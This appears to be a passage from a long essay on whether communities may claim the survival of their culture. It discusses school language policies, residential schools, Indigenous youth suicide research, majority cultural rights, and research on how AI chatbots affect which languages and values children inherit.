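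Other immigrants reacted less. In *Did the Americanization Movement Succeed?*, Lleras-Muney and Shertzer (2015) studied English-only school laws between 1910 and 1930 and found moderate gains in literacy for some children, mainly in cities or in families whose parents spoke little English. On average the laws made almost no difference to English fluency, schooling or army service, according to a summary by SIOE, a society of institutional economists. The children were already learning English quickly. Language laws will have little effect where people are already learning the language, and they may do harm if they single out a group as disloyal.

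Fouka (2023) briefly reviews such cases in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*. She reports that schooling helped create a common identity in nineteenth-century France. It backfired in Prussia, where spending on German schools strengthened Polish identity among the Polish minority, and in Turkey, where the state made education secular. She concludes that assimilation is more likely to work when the goal is attainable, when people gain a lot from joining the majority, and when the state enforces its rules strictly. Her list of successes includes Catalonia, based on the 2013 study, but Catalonia no longer seems to belong on it.

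Fouka's conditions mostly favour large states over minorities. A small nation can rarely offer its young people as much as English does, and it seldom has the power to enforce anything strictly. Caminal and colleagues note that in the 1880s Spain enrolled only 42% of children in primary school, compared with 75% in France. They think this is probably why Catalan, Galician and Basque remain fairly strong while France's smaller languages are close to extinction.

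### Schools built to end a culture

Canada's residential schools met the condition of strict enforcement by using force. Economists have tried to measure how the schools affected their pupils later in life. Comparing former pupils with other Indigenous people would be misleading, because officials didn't choose children at random. Feir's *The long term effects of forcible assimilation policy* therefore uses changes in national policy that affected regions differently, depending on how powerful the Catholic Church was in each. These changes altered a child's chance of attending for reasons that had little to do with her own family.

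Feir found that the average school substantially increased both cultural and economic assimilation. Former pupils were less likely to speak an Indigenous language or take part in traditional activities, and did better in education and work. The economic gains did not extend to the worst schools. In *The Long Term Effects of Forcible Assimilation Policy* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, she reports suggestive evidence that highly abusive schools brought only cultural loss.

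The effects also reached the next generation. Feir (2015), in *The Intergenerational Effect of Forcible Assimilation Policy on Education*, found that children whose mothers had attended a residential school were healthier by some measures but did worse in education. This combination is hard to interpret, and it fits neither the view that the schools only taught skills nor the view that they were harmful in every respect.

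Gregg (2018), in *The long-term effects of American Indian boarding schools*, matched school enrolment from reservations in the United States between 1911 and 1932 with recent census data. Reservations that had sent more children to distant boarding schools now have more people who speak only English, higher incomes, less poverty and more high school graduates. To check whether this was only because richer reservations had sent more children, he also used the distance to the nearest boarding school that later closed, and got similar results.

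These findings concern language, cultural practice and income, and give little evidence about identity. People who speak only English may feel as Navajo or Dene as their grandparents did. Later surveys also omit the children who died at the schools, and figures about a reservation omit people who moved away. Income statistics don't record what it was like to lose one's parents at six. Gregg warns, in a passage reproduced by the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that his results are not "an endorsement of coercive assimilation", since costs he could not observe might outweigh the gains.

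The ban on German in schools strengthened German identity, while boarding schools weakened Indigenous languages. The two sets of studies are compatible because German-American children went home every afternoon to parents who could make up for the lesson, and boarding schools removed that possibility. In terms of Patten's distinction between who teaches and what they teach, the ban changed one school subject, while the boarding schools took over most of the children's upbringing.

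Schools can destroy a language more easily than they can restore it. A boarding school had only to stop children from speaking their language for a few years to leave them with little to pass on, whereas an immersion school has to produce enough adults who are fluent enough to speak the language to their babies, even when they are tired and English would be easier.

### Do schools pass on values?

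Hardly any of this research measured values, unless support for Catalan independence counts as one, and the effect on that was close to zero. Fouka's 2016 version cites a few studies that come closer. The best known, by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, used the gradual introduction of new politics textbooks in Chinese high schools between 2004 and 2010 to measure their effect. Among students at Peking University, those who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. This is good evidence that a curriculum can change political attitudes, at least among an elite and within a few years of leaving school. It doesn't show that the students will still hold those attitudes at fifty or teach them to their children.

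By contrast, a study in Kenya found that schooling did not pass on the national identity that the curriculum promoted. The study compared schools chosen at random to let girls compete for scholarships with similar schools where they could not. The scholarships led girls to get more education, and they became less willing to accept that men may beat their wives and children. But they did not become more attached to the nation, and if anything identified more with their own ethnic group.

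Religious communities that want to pass on their values have better reason to care about schools. The sociologist Thomas Meyers studied an Amish settlement in Indiana in the 1990s and found that people who had attended Amish schools were less likely to leave than people who had attended public ones. But stricter parents tend to choose Amish schools, and they may keep their children in the church whatever school the children attend. Separating the effect of schools from the effect of parents would take something like the Catalan reform, which sent whole age groups to different schools.

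Quebec's Quiet Revolution shows that controlling schools does not settle what pupils will believe. The Catholic Church had run nearly all of the province's French-language schools, with the support of most parents, yet the people who broke with the Church had been its pupils.

### Cultural continuity and youth suicide

Some defenders of survival claims argue that young people suffer when a community can't pass on its culture. They most often cite a 1998 study by the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde, which compared youth suicide rates between 1987 and 1992 across nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia. The overall rate was several times that of other young people in the province, but rates varied greatly between communities, and more than half had no youth suicides.

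Chandler and Lalonde looked for six signs of what they called cultural continuity: whether a community had pursued a land claim, had a degree of self-government, had a building for cultural activities, and controlled its own schooling, its police and fire services, and its health services. Communities with none of the six had about 138 youth suicides a year per 100,000 young people, while communities with all six had none during the study period.

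In 2007, Darcy Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde added language to six other factors, using census answers about who could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. Youth suicide rates were almost zero in the few communities where at least half the members could do so, and language predicted the rates even after the researchers accounted for the other six factors.

The differences are striking, and they make it harder to treat suicide as something that afflicts Indigenous people in general. But because they are differences between communities, they don't show that control or language prevents suicide. The young people who died may have spoken the language better than their friends did, since one member's fluency can't be inferred from a community's average. Suicides could also reduce a community's control, because a community in which several teenagers have killed themselves may have no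 energy left to negotiate a land claim or take over a clinic. Or something else, such as a steady income, capable leaders or distance from a city, could produce both the institutions and the lower rate.

Small numbers make this worse. A community with fifty young people and a true suicide rate of 100 per 100,000 a year, which is very high, would still have about a 78% chance of recording no suicides over five years. Pooling communities reduces this problem, but only a few had all six factors or a majority of speakers, so one or two deaths could change the results considerably. Better evidence would come from following the same communities before and after they took over their schools, and comparing them with others still waiting to do so.

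A newer and much broader review, *Health effects of Indigenous language use and revitalization* (Whalen and colleagues, 2022), examined 130 publications from the Americas, Australia and New Zealand. About 62% of the outcomes were better where people used or learned their ancestral language, 21% were worse and the rest showed no difference. The results lean in favour of language, but the count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and many of them, good and bad, could reflect income or access to health care.

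Nunavut, the mainly Inuit territory in northern Canada, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that language alone protects the young. Most Inuit there can speak Inuktut, a far larger share than speak their Indigenous language in nearly any First Nations community in British Columbia, and they are the majority in the territorial government. Yet Nunavut's suicide rate has for decades been many times the Canadian average, and it is highest among young men. Crowded housing, poverty and the forced upheavals of the mid-twentieth century probably explain much of this, and a language can survive all of them while its speakers are in great distress.

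## Can a majority culture make the same claim?

Inuit are the majority in Nunavut but a very small minority in Canada, so whether they count as a minority depends on where one draws the boundary. Latvia has a Russian minority, but Patten points out in *Populist Multiculturalism* that the Baltic peoples look like tiny minorities beside the Russian population of the wider region. He adds that arguments for minority rights appeal to preservation, recognition and identity, none of which depends on a group being outnumbered.

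A present civilization has no larger society around it whose schools and courts put it at a disadvantage, so it can't simply borrow an argument that minorities such as the Haida or the Catalans direct at a more powerful neighbour. National majorities are the nearest existing case. They already run their own schools, courts and legislatures, but many of their members still fear that their culture will disappear.

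### Orgad's vulnerable majorities

*The Cultural Defense of Nations* (2015), by the Israeli legal scholar Liav Orgad, makes the best-known case for majority rights. Orgad starts from the fact that liberal democracies already use immigration and citizenship law to defend the majority's culture, often in ways that violate the liberal values they mean to protect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on culture, for example, the Netherlands made would-be migrants from mostly Muslim countries watch a film that showed gay men kissing and a topless woman, and pass a test, before they could enter. Orgad wants to separate justified ways of defending a majority culture from unjustified ones.

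In his view, a majority can claim cultural rights when it is vulnerable, for example because a minority once dominated it, its share of the population is falling, or it is outnumbered in its region. He draws on arguments made in defense of minorities, Kymlicka's that people need a secure culture to be free, and Margalit and Halbertal's that people have a right to their identity. A Dane needs options and an identity as much as a Catalan does, so if either argument gives Catalans a general right to keep their culture, it gives Danes one too. Kymlicka's point about equality explains why minorities need help more often, but not why a majority that was losing its culture should have no claim.

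Patten avoids this conclusion by rejecting both arguments and keeping only his own principle of fair treatment, which has the practical advantage that a state can apply it to everyone at once. If Danish-speakers and Turkish-speakers in the same town both had a right to their culture's survival, the town might be unable to satisfy both, but it can treat both fairly even if one language declines.

A majority can also argue that its culture would not survive anywhere else. If Danish dies out in Denmark, it is gone, whereas Turkish will survive in Turkey whatever happens to it in Copenhagen. This is a good reason for Danish to be the language of Danish schools and government, as it already is. But it doesn't justify discouraging Turkish families from speaking Turkish at home, because the survival of Danish does not depend on their stopping.

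The powers that Orgad derives from his theory are fairly mild. He would ask immigrants to accept basic liberal-democratic principles before admission, and the country's own constitutional principles before they become citizens. *Cultural majorities, constitutional essentials, and cosmopolitan citizenship* (Verfassungsblog, 2016) calls this two-stage process sensible at first sight, but warns that it could be counter-productive.

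It is also doubtful that such requirements protect a culture. Patten argues that racism and religious extremism should be opposed because they threaten other people's rights and equal standing, and that this reason would be just as good in a country where most people were racists. So a majority that defends equality between men and women does not need to say that equality is part of its heritage. If heritage is all it can cite in defense of a value, it has only the weaker argument that people are attached to that value.

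Orgad and the sociologist Ruud Koopmans later edited *Majorities, Minorities, and the Future of Nationhood* (2022), a collection in which defenders and critics debate these rights. In his contribution, *Are there any cultural majority rights?*, Bauböck (2022) complains that politicians who speak for national majorities have hijacked the multiculturalists' language of victimhood and oppression. *The Majority Oppressed*, a critical chapter published elsewhere, adds that theories of majority rights promise to appease voters who are turning to the radical right. These are reasons to examine such claims closely, but an argument can be sound even if bad politicians use it, and a majority's fears may be justified.

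### Miller on the public culture

The Oxford political philosopher David Miller thinks people have a standing interest in controlling "the public culture of their country", even if they belong to a majority that is not vulnerable (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on immigration). This culture consists of the norms, values and practices that citizens share. He argues that people who share a public culture trust each other more and are therefore more willing to make sacrifices for each other, for instance by paying for welfare policies that mainly help the worst off. He doesn't claim that any one of these norms, values or practices is valuable in itself. Newcomers can come to share the culture, but that takes time, so Miller would let a state control how many it admits.

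People who want to immigrate also have interests, and Miller has to show that these don't automatically override the majority's claim. His essay *Immigration* (2005) distinguishes freedoms people have a right to from freedoms that would merely be nice to have. He would like to be able to buy an Aston Martin tomorrow, but nobody is obliged to make that possible. The comparison may fit a well-paid engineer who would rather live in Oslo than Stockholm, but it does not fit a refugee. Many scholars who accept that a majority's culture matters deny that it could justify turning away people who lack safety or enough to live on.

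Miller applies the same idea to public space. In 2009 Swiss voters approved a constitutional ban on new minarets. Miller (2014) thinks the human right to freedom of religion is too limited to rule out such a ban, and that national identity can justify overriding the equal treatment of cultures in public space. He would even let a Christian majority put up crucifixes, and no other faith's symbols, in classrooms. But he faults the Swiss decision because he holds that the content of a national identity must stay open to democratic deliberation. A referendum is democratic in one sense, but a constitutional ban prevents a town from approving a minaret even if its Muslim residents persuade their neighbours.

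Miller's condition matters because it prevents a majority from treating its present identity as final. His argument about trust is less convincing when he applies it to symbols. If a public culture is meant to help citizens trust one another, a school that displays only the majority's faith may undermine that trust by teaching some pupils that the country isn't really theirs. Thompson (2018), writing on Miller's theory, stresses that people need spaces where they can express themselves and feel at home. *Who belongs to the “historic nation”?* (2024) goes further and argues that liberal appeals to religious heritage help make the far right's version possible.

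A majority may also drop its own traditions without gaining any power over other people's. Discover Society's *Majorities, Minorities and Multiculturalism* (2018) argues that a majority may choose not to have its religion taught in common schools, but should not be able to veto the teaching of a minority's faith to children whose families want it. Similarly, Christians who need no special food at school have no right to stop the school from serving kosher or halal meals.

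### Don't majorities get their way by voting?

A common objection is that a majority doesn't need rights, because it can vote for what it wants. In a review quoted in Mosaic's *Majorities Have Rights, Too* (2016), the legal scholar Anna Su traces this assumption to James Madison, who thought that the majority could take care of itself and that the constitution should keep it from disregarding minorities.

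Patten replies that the power to pass a law, such as one closing the border or banning a building, does not settle whether it is right to pass it. Orgad adds that majorities are less secure than Madison supposed, and lists nine recent developments, including changes in migration, that have weakened them.

The objection is still partly right. A minority usually asks for a right because somebody else controls the government, so it needs a claim that the government must honour. A majority already controls the government, so it needs moral permission to use that power in its own favour. The burden would fall mostly on minorities, would-be immigrants and the majority's own dissenters.

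### Scheffler's case for letting cultures change

In his 2007 essay *Immigration and the Significance of Culture*, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that immigration inevitably changes both the newcomers and the country they join, and that neither group has a general right to remain unchanged. He rejects what he calls strong preservationism, the view that a state should insulate cultures from change, because cultures survive by changing. People keep an inheritance alive by extending it to situations earlier generations never faced. To do that they need the ordinary liberal freedoms and a fair share of opportunities and resources, and Scheffler thinks these will mostly be enough without special cultural rights for either group.

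According to Garthoff's *Equality and Tradition*, a review of the book that reprints the essay, part of Scheffler's argument is that people do not regard cultures as sources of authority in the way they regard religions or moral convictions. A Catholic who fasts in Lent may think that God requires it, but a Dutch woman who cycles to work doesn't think she has to because she is Dutch. Scheffler also suggests that routines and traditions give people something like a home in time, and connect them with people who lived before them and will live after them.

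The Philosophical Salon's *How Not to Be Replaced* warns that a culture too tightly bound to its past will lose out to a more adaptable one. The Amish are an exception. They have changed far less than their neighbours, yet their numbers double roughly every twenty years because they have large families and most of their children stay. Few majorities, however, would accept the discipline needed to resist change this way.

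Scheffler's argument is strongest for large, secure cultures. English literature absorbed French, Greek and Indian influences without anyone protecting it, and there is more of it than ever. But liberal freedoms belong to individuals, and individuals who each choose sensibly can together lose something that nearly all of them wanted to keep, as Taylor saw with French schools. Freedom of speech also doesn't provide the money for a television station in Icelandic. Scheffler was writing about immigration, so his argument doesn't settle what a state owes to peoples it conquered.

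### Where Patten thinks a majority may protect its culture

Patten gives majorities less right to protect their culture than Orgad does, but more than Scheffler does. He assumes a society that already protects civil rights, economic opportunity and democracy, and asks when a majority there may still use the law on behalf of its culture. Many policies that seem to do this are justified by the interests of immigrants or of all citizens. For example, a government may teach immigrants the national language so that they can get good jobs, or so that everyone can take part in the same debates. It claims a majority right only if it teaches the language in order to save it, which will rarely be necessary because immigrants' children normally learn the majority's language anyway.

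He allows a majority to correct unequal recognition. In South Africa, public institutions kept favouring the white minority's culture after apartheid ended, and many countries inherited universities, street names and a language of government from a colonial power. A majority in this position can ask for as much recognition as the formerly dominant minority still enjoys, and sometimes for more, to repair lasting damage.

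Patten also thinks a majority may solve collective action problems like the one over French schools. Dutch-speakers in Belgium faced such a problem before the 1960s even though they were the majority, because French had more prestige. Owners in Barcelona or Florence face one too when they love the old neighbourhood but let their flats to tourists. Some residents won't care about the neighbourhood or the language, and Patten thinks a state may bind them only if they are few and the burden on them is small.

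He lets voters take their culture into account in choices where the state wrongs nobody whichever way it decides, such as whether to join the European Union. He includes the level of immigration among these choices, with exceptions for refugees, people in economic need and family members, and he generally rules out selection by race or religion. His example of someone a state could turn away for cultural reasons is a person who wants to live near a warm beach. Most migrants want work or a family life, which are weightier interests, so the majority's discretion may be narrower than it sounds.

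### Four features that support a claim

These arguments, together with those for minorities, suggest four features that make a survival claim stronger. A group can have one without the others.

| Feature | How it supports the claim | Can a majority show it? |
|---|---|---|
| A more powerful outsider | Others decide much of what shapes the group's children | Small nations can, beside a large neighbour or a global language |
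| A past wrong | Someone owes repair for damage that persists | Formerly colonized or subjugated majorities can |
| Unfair background conditions | Public institutions favour another culture | Seldom, because the majority's culture is usually the default |
| Members' own continuing consent | The policy gives members what they want, and they can end it | Often, but only for the members who agree |

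Immigrants are rarely powerful outsiders. They usually arrive with less money and influence than the people around them, and their children attend schools that the majority runs. In Iceland, which Patten mentions as a small nation that may feel beleaguered, the powerful outside influences are more likely to be foreign media, investors, tourists and the pull of English.

A majority that appeals to a past wrong also has to consider who took part in it. Soviet rule imposed Russian on Latvia, which helps to explain why Latvian needed support. Between 2023 and 2025, Latvia moved all its schools to teaching in Latvian, including schools that had taught partly in Russian. Patten thinks members of a formerly dominant minority may forfeit equal recognition if they took part in the injustice, but a girl born to a Russian-speaking family in Riga in 2015 had no part in it. The policy therefore has to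 be fair to her as well, by the same tests that apply to Quebec's schools.

Consent is the feature that majorities can show most easily, but it gives the claim the least support on its own. An election shows that most voters want something, but not that the people who will bear the burden want it, or what voters' children will want. Consent supports a claim only while members can still withdraw it, so a majority can't use it to justify a rule that its descendants couldn't repeal.

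### Flags on English lampposts

In the summer of 2025, people across England hung St George's crosses and Union flags from lampposts in a campaign called Operation Raise the Colours. Some councils took the flags down. Supporters described the flags as patriotic, while opponents saw them as a message to immigrants and their children that they didn't belong. The British commentator David Goodhart treats the campaign as part of a larger question. In *Do Majorities Have Rights?*, he says the White British majority is in sharp decline and asks whether national solidarity can survive if ethnic majorities don't. About 74% of people in England and Wales described themselves as White British in the 2021 census, down from 80% ten years earlier.

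The strongest claim here is to equal treatment. People may fly the national flag from their own houses whatever their neighbours think, and if a council leaves other groups' flags on its lampposts, it should not single out the English flag for removal. But equal treatment gives nobody a right to hang flags on lampposts, since a council may remove them all.

The claim that newcomers should learn English is also strong, but for the reasons Patten distinguishes from majority rights, not because English is in danger. In the same census, about 91% of people gave English, or Welsh in Wales, as their main language, and no language has a more powerful position in the world.

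The demand for lower immigration, to slow the pace of change, is weaker but respectable. Miller's argument about trust supports it if trust falls when people arrive faster than they can settle in, and Patten would let voters weigh it within his limits. Neither argument depends on the newcomers' colour. The same concern has more force in Welsh-speaking villages where the incomers are mostly English, because there the newcomers speak the more powerful language. Gwynedd, in north-west Wales, charges second-home owners a large council tax premium, partly so that local people can afford to stay.

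The claim that White British people should remain a majority is the weakest, and the four features give it almost no support. No outside power has taken over their schools, nobody owes them repair for suppressing their culture, and public institutions already work in their language and keep their holidays. Many of them do want to remain a majority, but a policy that secured it would have to treat other citizens' children as a problem. In a lecture, the former Labour minister Denham (2026) mentions white working-class voters who might perceive a loss of political voice, and he links such tensions to competition for good jobs, housing and health care. Those voters have a claim on the government as citizens, whatever happens to the ethnic balance.

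Goodhart could answer that solidarity needs a settled core for newcomers to join. He may be right, but that core need not be White. On Patten's account, newcomers' children can carry a culture on, and a racial group is generally not a culture, because its members don't go through a distinct upbringing. A Sikh nurse's daughter who goes to school in Wolverhampton and speaks English to her friends will help English culture continue, so a policy meant to limit the number of children like her would leave that culture with fewer future members.

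## Is AI changing which languages and values are passed on?

On Patten's account, a culture continues if its own members shape the upbringing of the next generation. Outsiders have long influenced that upbringing as teachers, officials and broadcasters. Many children now also talk to chatbots, which run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. A few companies, mostly American or Chinese, build the leading models. When a Catalan girl does her homework with a Californian company's chatbot, that company helps shape her upbringing, and people in Catalonia have had little say in how the chatbot answers her.

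AI might weaken transmission by giving families another reason to use a widely spoken language, or by introducing children to values that their elders do not share. It might also help a small language, since a program that speaks it is always available. Researchers have measured fairly well how far AI systems lean towards some languages and outlooks, but they know much less about whether this changes what people pass on.

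### How much children use chatbots

The JED Foundation, a US mental health organization, surveyed more than 5,500 pupils aged nine to seventeen in 21 schools between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci ChatGPT uporabljajo tudi za tolažbo*, a Slovenian report. Of those pupils, 90% had used a chatbot, about 58% used one for schoolwork, and 57% turned to one when they were sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of thirteen, but nearly half of the nine-to-twelve-year-olds in another survey had used one, according to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

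Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure for confiding, with 12% of American teenagers saying they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The wording probably explains much of the difference. KJZZ quotes a fifteen-year-old in Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would surely count in the JED survey, but he might not call that emotional support. Bibaleze notes that many young people don't think of such conversations as seeking help.

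All three surveys cover the United States, and none included questions about whether chatbots change what children believe. The nearest thing to evidence of a lasting effect on young people is a set of preliminary findings by the psychologist Anne Maheux and her colleagues, reported in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026), that middle schoolers who use chatbots for companionship grow lonelier over time. Lonelier children may also spend less time with the people who would pass on a language, but that is a guess.

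### Which languages AI handles well

English makes up about 41% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, each make up about 0.0001%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages by having each model translate English passages into another language and back. A panel of AI judges, checked against professional translators, scored how much of the meaning was preserved. The scores closely tracked the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86). The paper, written by employees of the language-services company RWS, also reports that the penalty for small languages is shrinking as developers release new models.

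A second test used sentences involving grammatical rules that English lacks. Linguists wrote the sentences and kept the ones models did worst on. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models' most common error was accepting ungrammatical sentences. Such mistakes are a problem for a revived language, because learners who rarely meet a fluent speaker have nobody else to correct them. Models would presumably catch an ordinary beginner's errors more easily than the ones in this test.

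Newer and larger models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on languages with plenty of text and 79.4 on those with little, and the next-best model scored 64.4 on the latter. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the same evidence in English and in 16 other languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers scored on average 0.077 lower in the other languages, and the loss was generally larger for languages with fewer digital resources.

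The choice of model matters at least as much. On medical questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models in *HealMed* (2026) answered 79% to 84% correctly, while no open or specialized medical model exceeded 60%. A Zulu-speaking clinic that can't pay for a proprietary model therefore gets much less accurate answers.

Most of these languages are large by the standards of peoples who make survival claims. Zulu has millions of speakers, and M-GATE leaves out languages without a settled written standard, including Kurdish. Models have done poorly on the very small Indigenous languages that researchers have tested. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested what three somewhat older models could report about the grammar of 100 languages. Scores were among the lowest for Wichí, from the Gran Chaco in South America, and Kutenai,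 from British Columbia and the neighbouring US states. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), where guessing would get 50%, all models scored between 60% and 69% on the languages with the least text. The best scored about 99% on the largest languages.

Such gaps could affect transmission by changing a language's status, which is a term in Abrams and Strogatz's equation. A family that can get medical advice, tutoring and customer service from a machine only in English has one more reason to use English, which lowers the status of its own language. By the same reasoning, a machine that translates well between Galician and other languages could help Galician, because a family would lose less by living in it. Status is as hard to measure here as it was in the model, so it is unknown which effect is larger.

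AI that handles a language well can also favour one version of it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026), only 4.3% of New Zealanders speak te reo Māori fluently, yet ChatGPT answers fluently in the standardized Māori that schools teach. This helps pupils whose parents don't speak the language, but it does nothing for tribal dialects, and a child who learns from school and ChatGPT may never hear the one her great-grandmother spoke.

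### Whose values the answers resemble

Researchers usually study the values in chatbots' answers by asking the chatbots questions from international surveys and comparing their answers with those of people in each country. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues did this with five OpenAI models, using the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival, meaning a concern with economic and physical security, to self-expression, which includes tolerance and personal autonomy. The models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

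Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They could place ten on the map. All ten, including four from China, fell in the self-expression half, but they varied widely on the other axis. The remaining two gave no usable answers to some questions. Llama 3.1, for example, gave none on homosexuality and abortion.

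They also tested how stable these positions are. For each model and question, they added the variation from random sampling to the variation from rewording the prompt, then divided the sum by how much the models differed. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, meaning the noise was larger than the difference a researcher would be trying to detect. A friendlier or more combative prompt moved one model by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. The results are therefore good evidence that the models generally lean towards self-expression, but not that a particular chatbot has the values of, say, Sweden.

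It might seem that a chatbot would give a Jordanian more Jordanian answers if she wrote to it in Arabic. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, with 101 questions from the World Values Survey and thirteen countries. They measured the distance between each answer and the spread of answers that people in the country gave, from 0 to 1. With English questions, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.36. Asking in the local language changed it by 0.034 at most, and for three of the four models the answers moved slightly further away. (The distance would not be zero even for a typical Jordanian, since one answer can't match a population that disagrees.)

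The models did better when asked to predict how a person from the country would answer. For GPT-5.4, this cut the distance by 0.073, compared with 0.007 when the prompt only mentioned that the user came from there. So the training data evidently contain a good deal about what Jordanians think, but a girl in Amman who asks for advice gets little of it unless she asks what other Jordanians would say.

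Closing this gap would not obviously serve a survival claim. A chatbot that repeated the average Jordanian view of women's work would help parents who hold that view to pass it on, but their daughter would have one fewer way to encounter a different view. On the test that Habermas and Galston share, access to alternatives counts in a chatbot's favour. A minority would also gain nothing from answers that match a national average. A chatbot that gave Welsh-speakers the typical British answer would reproduce the majority's influence more accurately.

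### Do people take on what AI suggests?

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English, three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned participants to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

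When essays were converted to lists of numbers that capture meaning and style, the average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, an increase of a little under half a standard deviation. Using AI moved Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations towards how Americans write unaided, but moved Americans' essays only 0.12 towards Indians'. A program correctly identified the writer's country from 82.9% of leave requests written without AI and 60% of those written with it, which suggests that style changed as well as content. Correcting Indian writers' grammar does not explain the result, because AI suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

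The essays about Diwali show that writing with AI can leave out religious details, which would matter to a grandmother who wanted her family's religion to continue. One man who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with his family and honouring cows. An essay written with AI mentions lamps, fireworks and new clothes but not the goddess, and it describes "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any holiday.

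This experiment gives only limited evidence about whether AI changes people's values. Its significance tests treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as separate pieces of evidence, although only 118 people wrote the essays. The Indian participants did paid online work in English, and 85% had a degree, so they were probably closer to American culture than most Indians. The experiment also didn't measure participants' beliefs. Someone who lets a program finish a sentence about Diwali may still worship as before, and a fifty-word essay for a paid online study probably reveals little about a person's faith.

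Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rate their agreement again. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. It also changed opinions more than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7. The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to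 human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The effect had mostly worn off when the team contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's influence on donations had also disappeared.

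It is hard to say what this means for a child. The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade, which a homework assistant normally lacks, and it was arguing with adults about policy. But each conversation lasted about fourteen minutes, and a child may have thousands of them. The total effect could be large if each one shifts the child's views slightly in the same direction, or close to nothing if the shifts fade or go in different directions. Hackenburg and colleagues think the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI, and they warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. By Patten's test, this would count as outsiders shaping a successor group, even if no one in the company wanted to change a culture.

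None of this shows a lasting change in what a generation values. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a child who was ten then is fourteen now, and a survival claim concerns the values she will teach her own children. A change like the Catalan school reform might provide better evidence, for example if some schools introduced chatbots several years before similar schools did and researchers followed the pupils into adulthood.

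### Te Hiku Media's speech tools

Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organization in the far north of New Zealand, is a clear example of AI helping to revive a language. Its archive holds more than thirty years of recordings, including around 1,000 hours of people speaking te reo Māori, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku used material like this to build a speech recognition system that is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English (*Maori Text to Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*). Such a system can turn old recordings into text that learners can search. Te Hiku also made Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation, which the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes as an attempt to restore the native sound of the language.

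This helps where schools are weakest. An immersion teacher who learned Māori as an adult may have an English accent and pass it on to their pupils, whereas the people in the archive grew up speaking the language. But no app can make parents speak Māori to their children at home, and the evidence so far is about how accurate the tools are, not how many new speakers there are.

People who contribute recordings to Te Hiku do so by consent and keep ownership of them. A licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, forbids anyone to use the tools for discrimination or surveillance, and ITU reports that the organization requires every product to benefit Māori. With money from the New Zealand government, Te Hiku is also building Papa Reo, a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can make speech tools and keep control of their data (Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines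 to speak*). In the terms used for schools, this is fair support, because the state provides the money and the people make the decisions.

If Te Hiku published everything, the large companies' chatbots would probably speak better Māori, and many Māori children will use those chatbots whatever Te Hiku does. Defenders of guardianship can answer that a company with the recordings could also use an elder's voice however it liked, and could drop the language when it stopped being profitable. Both arguments have merit, and they may justify publishing some material, such as a phrasebook, while restricting other material, such as a recording of someone's dead grandmother.

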